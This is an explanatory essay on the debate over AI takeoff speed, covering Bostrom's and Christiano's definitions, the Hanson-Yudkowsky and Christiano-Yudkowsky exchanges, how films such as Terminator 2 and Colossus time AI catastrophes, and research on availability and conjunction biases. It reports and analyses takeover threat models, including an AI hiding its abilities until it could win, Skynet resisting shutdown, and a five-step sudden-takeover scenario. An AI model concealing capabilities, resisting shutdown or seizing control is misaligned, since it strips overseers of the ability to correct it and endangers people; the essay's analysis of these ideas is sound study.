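# Story pacing and the debate over AI takeoff speed

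## Takeoff speed and the claims made about stories

AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far more capable than people. Researchers and forecasters have argued for nearly two decades about how long it would take. Some expect days or even hours, and others expect years, with large effects on the world well before takeoff ends.

Some people doubt forecasts of a fast takeoff because they resemble a familiar film plot, in which a machine becomes brilliant overnight and seizes power. Others worry that the resemblance makes the forecasts too convincing, because people easily believe what they have already watched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *good-story bias* for the habit of overrating scenarios that make good stories. The gradual view also attracts suspicion. Perhaps people overlook it because it would make a dull film, or perhaps they trust it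 too readily because it sounds grown-up.

Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that retells the main rounds of the debate, a takeoff spread over years would give people time to test slightly weaker systems and bring governments on board. But nobody would control the result, because many states and companies would be competing at once. A sudden takeoff would allow no trial and error, so researchers would have to finish their safety work in advance, and whoever built the first system would control the whole process. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff should therefore work on getting the technical details right beforehand, while someone who expects a gradual one has more reason to work on steering governments and companies.

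### What counts as fast

Most later writers start from the takeoff classes in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves weeks unclassified. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches human level and ends when a machine is radically superintelligent, but both points are imprecise. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, allow an alternative endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

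In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that was meant to be easier to check and concerns only the world economy. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical failures of this test in estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory. A failure would be any doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or fewer, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the figures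 for that period are based on very little evidence. The Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff by this test. A takeoff that was fast in Christiano's sense would therefore be rare, with precedents only in the remote past.

A slow takeoff in this sense is still fast by ordinary standards. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year. The two definitions also cover different periods. Bostrom's starts at human-level AI, whereas Christiano's four-year doubling could happen before any machine matches a person. The same future could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's if weaker AI doubles the economy in four years and a human-level system then becomes superintelligent in an afternoon.

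Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff is a real forecast with some of this double character. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose researchers mostly favoured the gradual view. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He then expects superintelligence within one to twelve months. On Bostrom's scale that last step is moderate, and far from slow. Davidson measures what AI is capable of doing, and actual output would lag behind, so his numbers do not translate directly into Christiano's test. The reviewer compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

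Christiano also gives an example that only just counts as a slow takeoff under his test. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he supposes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two to four. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced almost nothing, so over those years the total grew from about one unit to two, and a little ordinary growth completes the doubling.

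Now suppose that AI output quadruples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do, for a total of one and a half units. In the four years before that, the economy grew by only about half. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

Christiano expects some things to soften this, mainly that people and AI working together will produce more than the two would separately. A commenter on the post replied that this effect is small enough to ignore in practice. When Christiano published the test, he gave a fast takeoff, as the test defines it, a 30 percent chance. In the later comment he raised this to 40 to 50 percent, almost all of it on futures close to the boundary, and gave less than 10 percent to anything like an instantaneous leap.

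The word "slow" has caused much confusion. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* explains that its writer had long assumed a slow takeoff takes more calendar time, but now weakly expects a smooth one to take less. It is clearer to keep *fast takeoff* for Bostrom's minutes to days and use *gradual takeoff* for one that lasts years and changes the world a great deal before it ends. A *discontinuity*, a jump in ability well above the earlier trend, is different from a fast takeoff, since the takeoff in the worked example above is fast by Christiano's test but has no jump.

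Better definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, treat takeoff speed as one of three main points on which forecasters disagree. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AI forecasts comes from differing definitions, but that people with similar training still draw very different conclusions from the same data.

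### The debate from 2008 to 2021

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the first long argument on the subject, in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment stands out.

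Hanson opened with a made-up company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. This looked like the time when tools that improve tools would outgrow the rest of the economy, if they ever could. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and which a small group with a few big ideas cannot supply. Yudkowsky replied that the important variable was how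 quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought this explained both the success of human brains and Engelbart's failure.

Bostrom put the question into an equation in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If its effort is proportional to its intelligence from then on and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls instead, its intelligence grows even faster. People call this feedback an *intelligence explosion*. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

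The equation alone cannot settle how fast takeoff would be, because exponential growth can have a doubling time of a day or of ten years. The writer of the reading-group notes did not think the argument held, and thought its weakest step was the claim that crossover would come soon after human level. To reach crossover, a project would have to produce more of its own useful inputs than the rest of the world produces for it. In an example from the notes, if Google made web search 10 percent faster, and its staff spent about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05 percent of its labour. This is a feedback loop, but it is far too weak to cause explosive growth.

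In 2018, Christiano argued that AI takeoff would be gradual. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful machine, he reasoned, someone can usually build a slightly worse one, which would still change the world. AI that is great at improving itself should come after AI that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre kind would already have sped up progress. He therefore expects upheaval before superintelligence arrives.

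Yudkowsky answered him at length in 2021, in dialogues that ended with the two of them talking directly. He argued that regulators could keep useful AI such as self-driving cars out of the economy for years, while an AI could cause a catastrophe without their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it could win. In either case, economic growth would look ordinary until very late. He also doubted that ability itself would rise smoothly, and his favourite evidence was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

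Christiano granted that the chimpanzee example was awkward for him. He argued that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements lay unused, whereas AI companies want useful products and will adopt any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky countered that humans had not been selected for nuclear engineering either, yet some small change in design had produced a mind general enough to do it, so such changes must exist. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the chimpanzee case should not carry much weight, which seems fair, since Yudkowsky himself had long said that analogies pointed in too many directions to decide the question.

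### How a story could bear on the question

Both men still used analogies. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, which was a large jump over earlier Go programs. Christiano preferred the Industrial Revolution, chess engines and ships. These comparisons may have faults, but they are all to real developments whose pace anyone can check, whereas a writer chooses the pace of an invented story. Someone who treats such a story as an observed case is relying on *fictional evidence*, even if they don't notice.

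A metaphor can also bring an image into a forecast without any plot. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objected that the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people imagine a bomb and violent disruption. He pointed out that takeoff speed concerns how fast the machines' intelligence changes, not how fast daily life does. He also argued that a takeoff of minutes to days would disrupt the world less than a longer one, as long as the designers had got the system's values right. This argument depends almost entirely on that condition, but his objection to the metaphor does not.

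A likeness to fiction could push belief in either direction, for either view, which gives four possibilities.

| | The likeness gains the view credit | The likeness costs the view credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Familiar: people already know the plot, so the scenario comes easily to mind and seems likely | Film-like: people recognise the plot and dismiss the scenario as fantasy |
| **Gradual takeoff** | Sober: the scenario reads like economic history, and people trust the tone | Dull: the scenario has no villain or climax, so people forget it or never picture it |

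These influences can operate at the same time, even in one person, and they may partly cancel each other out. Someone who has watched many robot films might find a sudden takeover easy to imagine and also be embarrassed to say so. Dullness probably keeps people from considering the gradual scenario at all, while the *film-plot objection* applies to a scenario that somebody has already considered. An economy that doubles in four years would still be eventful, so the gradual scenario is dull only in that it lacks a single decisive moment.

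Suppose someone says that fast takeoff is just the plot of a *Terminator* film. People can then make three separate claims, and they tend to shift from one to the next. One is that somebody remarked on the resemblance, which a quotation is enough to establish.

The quotation is weak evidence that the resemblance changed what the speaker believed, because the speaker may have rejected fast takeoff on Hanson's grounds and added the film as a jibe. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which similar readers judge the same forecast, some in a version that resembles a film and others in a version that does not, and the researcher compares their probabilities. A dated record of changed opinions is the next best evidence, if it includes reasons. For instance, Christiano's move from 30 percent to 40 or 50 percent is on record, and the considerations he set out with it concern how quickly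 AI output is growing and do not depend on a story.

The last claim, that the change was a mistake, is the hardest to support. Someone who lowers the probability they give to fast takeoff because it resembles a film could end up closer to the truth by accident. Lowering it might even be partly reasonable if the forecaster had taken the scenario from films and had no independent grounds for it. Calling the change a mistake requires some idea of how likely a fast takeoff is that does not come from stories, and the only sources for that are indirect, such as economic history, surveys of researchers and the measured pace of AI progress.

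## How quickly AI catastrophes unfold in fiction

People who raise the film-plot objection assume that films show a fast takeoff. They usually mean *The Terminator* (1984) or its 1991 sequel, which they remember for a military computer that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. But becoming self-aware and starting a war are different from becoming far more intelligent than people, and a storyteller can set the speed of each separately.

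An AI catastrophe in fiction can be timed in four ways. The *turn* is how long an ordinary machine takes to become hostile. The *growth* is how long its intelligence takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. The *fight* is how long people resist. The *outcome* is the time from the machine's arrival until people have died out, submitted or won. Only the growth corresponds to takeoff. A machine could turn on its makers in a second without getting any smarter, and a takeoff lasting one afternoon could be followed by thirty years of war or by none.

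### Four durations in eight works

The table gives these durations for eight works, including the most famous film examples and several stories in which machines improve themselves. The works are not a random sample, so the table can show which combinations exist but not how common each one is.

| Work | Turn | Growth | Fight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | None. Its repair machinery can be violent, but the Machine never rises against people | None | None | Years of worsening faults, then a worldwide breakdown that kills the people who depend on it |
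| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | About ten years, while a scientist alters some of the robots | Slight, and the scientist's doing | Short. The revolt covers the world before the main characters hear of it, and they die within a day | All people but one die, about ten years after the play opens |
| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | None. The enemies are alien invaders | Machines design better machines during the invasion | One war, against the aliens | The aliens wipe out humankind, and the newest machines defeat the aliens |
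| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Very soon after people switch it on | Fast, once it links up with its Soviet counterpart | Apparently days or weeks | The machine rules, and people live under it |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 25 days from going online to attacking | Within the same 25 days; no measure given | A nuclear strike, then war until 2029 | By the 1984 film's account, people win after about three decades |
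| *The Matrix* (1999) | Undated | Undated | An undated war, long enough for people to black out the sky | Machines still rule in about 2199 |
| *Her* (2013) | None | Months | None | The machines leave, months after going on sale |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | Unclear. People come to fear an uploaded scientist | Fast once he is online, then two years of inventions | Brief, near the end | A virus destroys him, and the world's networks with him, after about two years |

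*Terminator 2* has the most exact timing of the eight. The defence computer Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and learns "at a geometric rate", which sounds like an intelligence explosion, but the film gives no doubling time. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, quote the line in which Skynet "becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time, August 29th". When its operators try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says the machine decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond".

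Skynet turns on people very quickly, but the war lasts until 2029 and people win it. Skynet doesn't need much intelligence to start the war, because the military has already given it control of the missiles. A less intelligent computer with the same access could have done as much damage. *WarGames* (1983) has nearly that plot. Boyd points out in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* that its computer bears no ill will and treats nuclear war as a game.

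*Terminator 2* also spends almost no time on Skynet's rise. One character explains it in a short speech, and the rest of the film is a chase over a few days as the heroes try to prevent it. Viewers who come away with an impression of speed probably get it more from the chase than from the few sentences about machine learning.

*Colossus* comes much closer to what forecasters mean by a fast takeoff. An American defence computer discovers a Soviet one and demands a connection. The two begin with simple sums and soon reach mathematics that none of the scientists can follow. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Later attempts at sabotage fail, and by the end Colossus controls the world. Of the eight works, only this one combines quick growth in intelligence with a quick and lasting human defeat, and even here people survive.

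In *Her* and "The Last Evolution", machines improve themselves and humans never have to fight them. The operating systems in *Her* write their own upgrade and then leave their users. In Campbell's story, the machines defend humanity by building successors that build better successors. It is one of the clearest examples of machines improving machines in early science fiction.

In *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", people by contrast lose quickly, and to robots that are hardly more intelligent than before. The robots win because by then they do the world's work and serve as its soldiers, and people have stopped having children. In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the catastrophe builds gradually and ends suddenly. The characters forget how their Machine works, get used to its faults, and die when it fails. The Machine does some violence, when its repair worms drag back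 a man who has gone up to the surface and kill a woman who comes to help him, but this does not cause the catastrophe.

Of the machines in the table, only Skynet and Colossus turn hostile within weeks of being switched on. Machines grow more intelligent by some means of their own in five of the eight works, though this share is surely too high for fiction in general, since several of the works were chosen for that feature. Humans are defeated quickly only in *R.U.R.* and *Colossus*.

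Instant defeat should be rare in fiction, because an AI that wins in an afternoon, before anyone notices, leaves the writer with no conflict. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, notes that storytelling favours conflict and that a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might hide its abilities until it could win would make a poor film for the same reason, unless somebody found out in time.

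Endings follow the same pattern. Boyd sorted 157 films by how they end and counted 81 in which people avert the threat, 56 without any catastrophe and 20 in which the machines win for good. The exact figures are not very reliable, since this is one enthusiast's tally on a film blog and his text elsewhere puts the number of films at 61, but the gap between 81 and 20 is wide. People on screen usually beat the AI threat, which makes these films a strange model for a forecast whose main point is that people would have no chance to.

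### What surveys of AI fiction have counted

Better evidence would come from a large survey that recorded how long the catastrophe takes in each story. Several researchers have surveyed AI fiction on a large scale, but to answer other questions.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, cover the most ground, with 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sort what they found into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear:

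- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- machines that satisfy every desire, and people who no longer need one another
- power over others, and an uprising by the machines

Control links the two halves of each pair. None of the categories concerns speed. An uprising that takes one night and one that takes a century both belong under "uprising", so the scheme puts *Colossus* in the same category as a slow loss of control.

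Control is also the main theme of the Royal Society's findings. One speaker at the workshops had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. By its own account, the write-up is not a systematic review, and it deals mainly with the English-speaking West. It covers time mostly in terms of how far off the technology is. According to the write-up, many popular stories concern technology that was decades or centuries away, which is a separate question from how fast a machine would improve once built.

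*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) covers 113 films from the Internet Movie Database. It records each film's title, director, director's gender, distributor, genre, nationality, release date, budget and three measures of box-office takings, but not how much time the story covers. The study also used a program to group passages from the plot synopses, 565 pages in all, by the words that occur together.

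The word groups offer some indirect evidence of what films dwell on. The largest group, with 27 percent of the passages the program could classify, comes mainly from the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Its typical words include "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "run". The next largest, at 22 percent, comes mostly from *Star Wars* and has many words about ships and battles. None of the words that Peiro and colleagues list for the six groups refers to machines learning or improving themselves. The only unit of time listed is "year", in the group about people creating artificial beings. Synopses of chase films will mention running and shooting, so the lists do not prove that the machines never improve. But they fit the pattern in *Terminator 2*, where the fight takes up most of the film and the AI's growth is covered in a line or two.

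Other surveys have narrower aims. *Who makes AI?* counts the women among the AI researchers shown in the 142 most influential AI films from 1920 to 2020. Of the 116 researchers, who appear in 86 of the films, nine are women. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a trained model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries by whether they feature an AI character and whether it is friend or foe. It estimates that AI now appears in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films. Valdivia Alonso's *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (2026) studies nine popular films in more depth, focusing on how they make certain ways of governing AI look normal.

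Extending the table to a hundred films would be difficult because stories often leave these durations out. *The Matrix*, for example, is set after an AI takeover, and its characters do not even know which side attacked first. A survey might record "not stated" as often as a number. If most films never give the pace of the growth, the speed that people associate with film AI must come from something else, perhaps the pace of the action or the single date in *Terminator 2*.

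### Whether Skynet inspired the idea of fast takeoff

Some people think the forecast of a fast takeoff itself came from *The Terminator*. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator David Shapiro (daveshap) credits Yudkowsky with coining "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s for a transition lasting days or even hours, and calls the idea "clearly inspired by Skynet and The Terminator". By his account, the reasoning was that once an AI becomes sentient or starts improving itself, a cascade follows immediately and people lose control. He adds that nobody with a technical education thinks this remotely feasible. He cites nothing by Yudkowsky to support the link to the film.

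The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central part of that reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), nineteen years before Skynet appeared on screen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had been using the word "explosion" for this since 1959.

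Alan Turing raised this worry before Good did. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Turing thought that even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, they should feel greatly humbled. In *Terminator 2*, released forty years later, Skynet's operators try to turn off its power.

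Fiction did come before theory here, though, and Good acknowledged it. Straight after the passage on the intelligence explosion, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. He may or may not have known "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story in which machines design their own successors. So there is a case that stories, though not ones about Skynet, inspired the idea of an intelligence explosion, or at least kept it in circulation until a mathematician took it up.

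Good gave no timescale in that passage. Although the word "explosion" suggests speed, his argument would hold equally well if each generation of machines needed five years to design the next. The best-known early writer to describe the process as fast was Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction.

Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, because existing models of the world would no longer apply after it. He expected it to happen faster than any technical revolution so far, and to surprise perhaps even the researchers. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", the world would already be in what he called the Post-Human era. On Bostrom's scale, a month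 or two would be a moderate takeoff and a day or two a fast one. Vinge gave no calculation for either figure.

His reasons came mostly from biology and hardware. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do the same at much higher speeds would break just as sharply with the human past. For what comes after, he admitted, "I have only analogies to point to", and he named the rise of humankind. Yudkowsky later used much the same analogy when he compared humans with chimpanzees.

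In Vinge's picture, unlike in a *Terminator* film, the jump to superhuman intelligence follows a long, gradual build-up. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work for years beforehand, eventually causing true technological unemployment. He thought networks, and people working closely with computers, might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than pure AI. Davidson's much later model has a somewhat similar build-up.

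Vinge's 1993 essay came out after both *Terminator* films, so he could have absorbed the pace of their Skynet story without saying so. But his interest in the subject came first. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a magazine column from January 1983 as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity", and *The Terminator* reached cinemas in late 1984. Ten of the essay's 32 numbered sources are works of fiction, among them stories by Isaac Asimov, Larry Niven and Vinge himself, and neither *Terminator* film is on the list.

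For speed, Vinge cited a different story, Greg Bear's "Blood Music", published in June 1983, in which the new intelligence consists of engineered living cells. He wrote that Bear had pictured the major changes "happening in a matter of hours". This is the clearest documented case of a theorist taking a takeoff speed from a story, but it is fictional evidence only in a weak sense, because Vinge used the story to illustrate how extreme the change might be, and his argument would be the same without it.

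Vinge's essay also describes how the idea affected fiction. He thought science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel its effects. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully ran into what he called an opaque wall across the future, because they could not describe a world run by minds greater than their own. They had once set stories about such minds millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached the wall much sooner. Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but stopped just before the sentence about taking science fiction seriously.

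Shapiro's claim holds up only as a claim about the public. Skynet may well have shaped what most people picture when they hear "fast takeoff", whatever the theorists had in mind. According to the Royal Society, many British print and online news outlets illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. Shapiro himself uses "fast takeoff" to mean a steep rise in what AI systems can do over several years, and complains that the term has become useless now that it has both meanings. His remark about technical education is historically wrong, since Good and Vinge were both mathematicians.

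The earliest fears of machines displacing people involved a gradual takeover. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on human extinction, traces the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Amongst the Machines" (Beard and Torres, 2024). Butler, who had just read Darwin, imagined machines evolving while people grew more subservient to them "day by day". The essay describes no sudden awakening, and its only war is one that Butler urges people to declare on the machines.

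There is good evidence that stories have reached the people who study these risks. Beard and Torres write that early exposure to speculative fiction has had a strong personal influence on many scholars in their field. When the magazine *Whole Earth Review* published Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), its guest editor wrote in the introduction that the idea had haunted him since he came across it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned about AI in a newspaper article whose headline began with the title of the film *Transcendence*. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal notes that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov had invented as a storytelling device.

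Most of this concerns interest in AI risk rather than beliefs about takeoff speed. A researcher might take up AI risk because of a novel and still conclude, from economic history or computer hardware, that takeoff would last ten years. Hanson's story of the UberTool company reads like a thriller, but he wrote it to argue for the gradual view.

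## Whether familiar stories make a sudden takeover seem likelier

Someone who has seen *Terminator 2* can picture a machine turning on its makers within weeks, even if they have never thought about takeoff. That picture may affect how they judge a later forecast, but only if the scenes come to mind easily when somebody mentions dangerous AI and the person takes this ease as a sign that such events are likely. Stories also contain many specific details, which make a scenario feel more convincing than a bare statement would, although each one makes it less probable.

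Psychologists have tested most of this, usually on subjects far from AI. It is doubtful whether what people remember from films has much to do with takeoff speed.

### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or probable something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, studied it in experiments with 877 people. Ease of recall generally matched real frequency, so the habit is sensible, but other things also affect recall, and these led people to wrong judgments. Yudkowsky's essay, also titled *Availability*, gives an example from 1978. People told researchers that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, which is really twice as common, presumably because they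 hear more about murders.

Fictional events seem to have some effect on people's sense of how common things are, as news reports of real murders do. Students who watch a lot of soap operas give higher estimates of how common luxury goods and habits are than light viewers do, and they answer faster, perhaps because examples come to mind more easily. But people choose what they watch, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

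Stories can have this effect even on people who don't believe them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, noted that viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. He thought people instead treat such a film as a historical case from some other planet. They hear "suppose we build a very smart AI" and object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He had also made this mistake himself. Someone argued that connecting brains to computers would add little intelligence, and cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised he was defending the abilities of a person who never existed. According to the page *generalization from fictional evidence*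 on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments took place, he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk.

Imagining an event can make it seem likelier, even without a film. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine that one of the candidates had won. The first of his two experiments had 97 participants. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did, and vice versa. Earlier researchers had found that people who explain how something might happen come to think it likelier, and had attributed this to the new causal links people make. Carroll suspected that making the event easier to imagine was enough.

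This carries over to takeoff fairly well, but people asked about takeoff have much less to go on than the students in 1976, who had polls and months of news to weigh against a few minutes of imagining. A mental picture might therefore sway them more, though Carroll's result cannot show that.

Later work suggests that the effect can last and can grow with repetition. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* (Gaesser, 2013) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined the benefits of cable television said they were more willing to subscribe, and their estimates predicted who had subscribed two to three months later. This result applies poorly to takeoff speed, because people choose whether to buy cable and picturing the purchase may lead them to make it, whereas picturing a fast takeoff doesn't make takeoff faster. Szpunar and Schacter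 had people imagine the same future event, such as a job interview or a first date, several times. Each event came to seem more plausible with repetition, and events imagined with more detail, ease and emotion also seemed more plausible. This resembles watching a series of similar films, except that the events were personal and ordinary.

Unlikely events may be the closer comparison. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with an incriminating DNA match. They gave more weight to the defence that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Like people judging takeoff, the jurors could not draw on experience, and a small chance mattered more to them because they could picture it.

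How easily examples come to mind seems to matter more than how many there are. People asked to recall twelve occasions when they were assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall twelve when they were not, because twelve are hard to come up with. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave people another explanation for the difficulty. If the same is true of films, someone who notices that a scenario feels likely because they have watched it should trust that feeling less.

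These results suggest that a story makes its own events seem more likely, and in films about AI those events are mostly fights that people win. Yudkowsky made a similar point about *The Matrix*, which brings to mind robot armies beating humans after a long struggle rather than a superintelligence winning at once. If films affect judgement in this way, they should make both a robot war and a human victory seem more likely, and they might even make a quick, silent defeat harder to imagine.

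A sudden betrayal is different from a sudden growth in ability. Skynet turns on people quickly, and viewers who confuse the two could conclude that machines become superintelligent overnight. This seems the most believable way for films to make a fast takeoff seem likelier, though a careful forecaster would not make that mistake.

### How detail can mislead

Adding a condition to a statement cannot make it more probable, but people often judge the more detailed statement likelier, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

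Another of their examples is much closer to AI forecasting. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario required an invasion as well as a break. The invasion supplied a cause that helped people see how the break might come about.

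An account of a sudden AI takeover supplies causes in the same way. Suppose a forecaster tells it in five steps:

1. A company builds an AI as able as its best researchers.
2. The AI makes itself far more capable within days.
3. The company does not notice in time.
4. The AI gains control of something that people depend on.
5. Every attempt to stop it fails.

Suppose also that each step has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that every step so far has happened is 80 percent after the first, then 64, 51, 41 and finally 33. A listener who finds every step quite likely may conclude that the whole story is quite likely, even though by the listener's own figures it probably won't happen. If a screenwriter adds that the attack consists of missiles fired at Russia, and this has a one-in-four chance, the film will probably be better, but the chance of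 the whole story drops to 8 percent.

This calculation is easy to misuse. Each 80 percent must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened, and an AI that had become far more capable within days would have a better chance of escaping notice and defeating resistance. If the last three steps each have a 95 percent chance, the probability of the whole story rises from 33 percent to about 55 percent. Both figures apply only to this one story, and a takeover could be sudden in other ways. If there were three independent routes with a 20 percent chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 49 percent. So a low probability for a detailed story does not imply a low probability for sudden takeovers in general.

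Each added detail makes a gradual scenario less probable, just as it does a fast one. The mistake of judging a story likelier because it is detailed would favour fast takeoff only if people usually encountered the fast view as a detailed story and the gradual view as a trend line or a general claim.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives a reason why stories are particularly bad at showing this loss. A novelist cannot write that the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. The novelist has to choose one, and has to settle every other detail the same way. A short label for the finished plot, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", then makes all these choices look like a single idea.

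He illustrated how much evidence it takes to single out one possibility by counting in bits, each of which halves the number still open. For example, picking out one future from 2^100 takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four candidates remain, and two more bits would identify the right one. So nearly all the evidence goes into finding a possibility that deserves consideration, and someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped that step.

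Yudkowsky's argument is a much better reason to dismiss a specific plot than to dismiss a particular takeoff speed. There are perhaps four or five rough answers to how long takeoff would take, from hours to decades, so it takes hardly any evidence to justify considering "days". Someone could reject everything in *The Matrix* on those grounds and still have no reason to reject fast takeoff.

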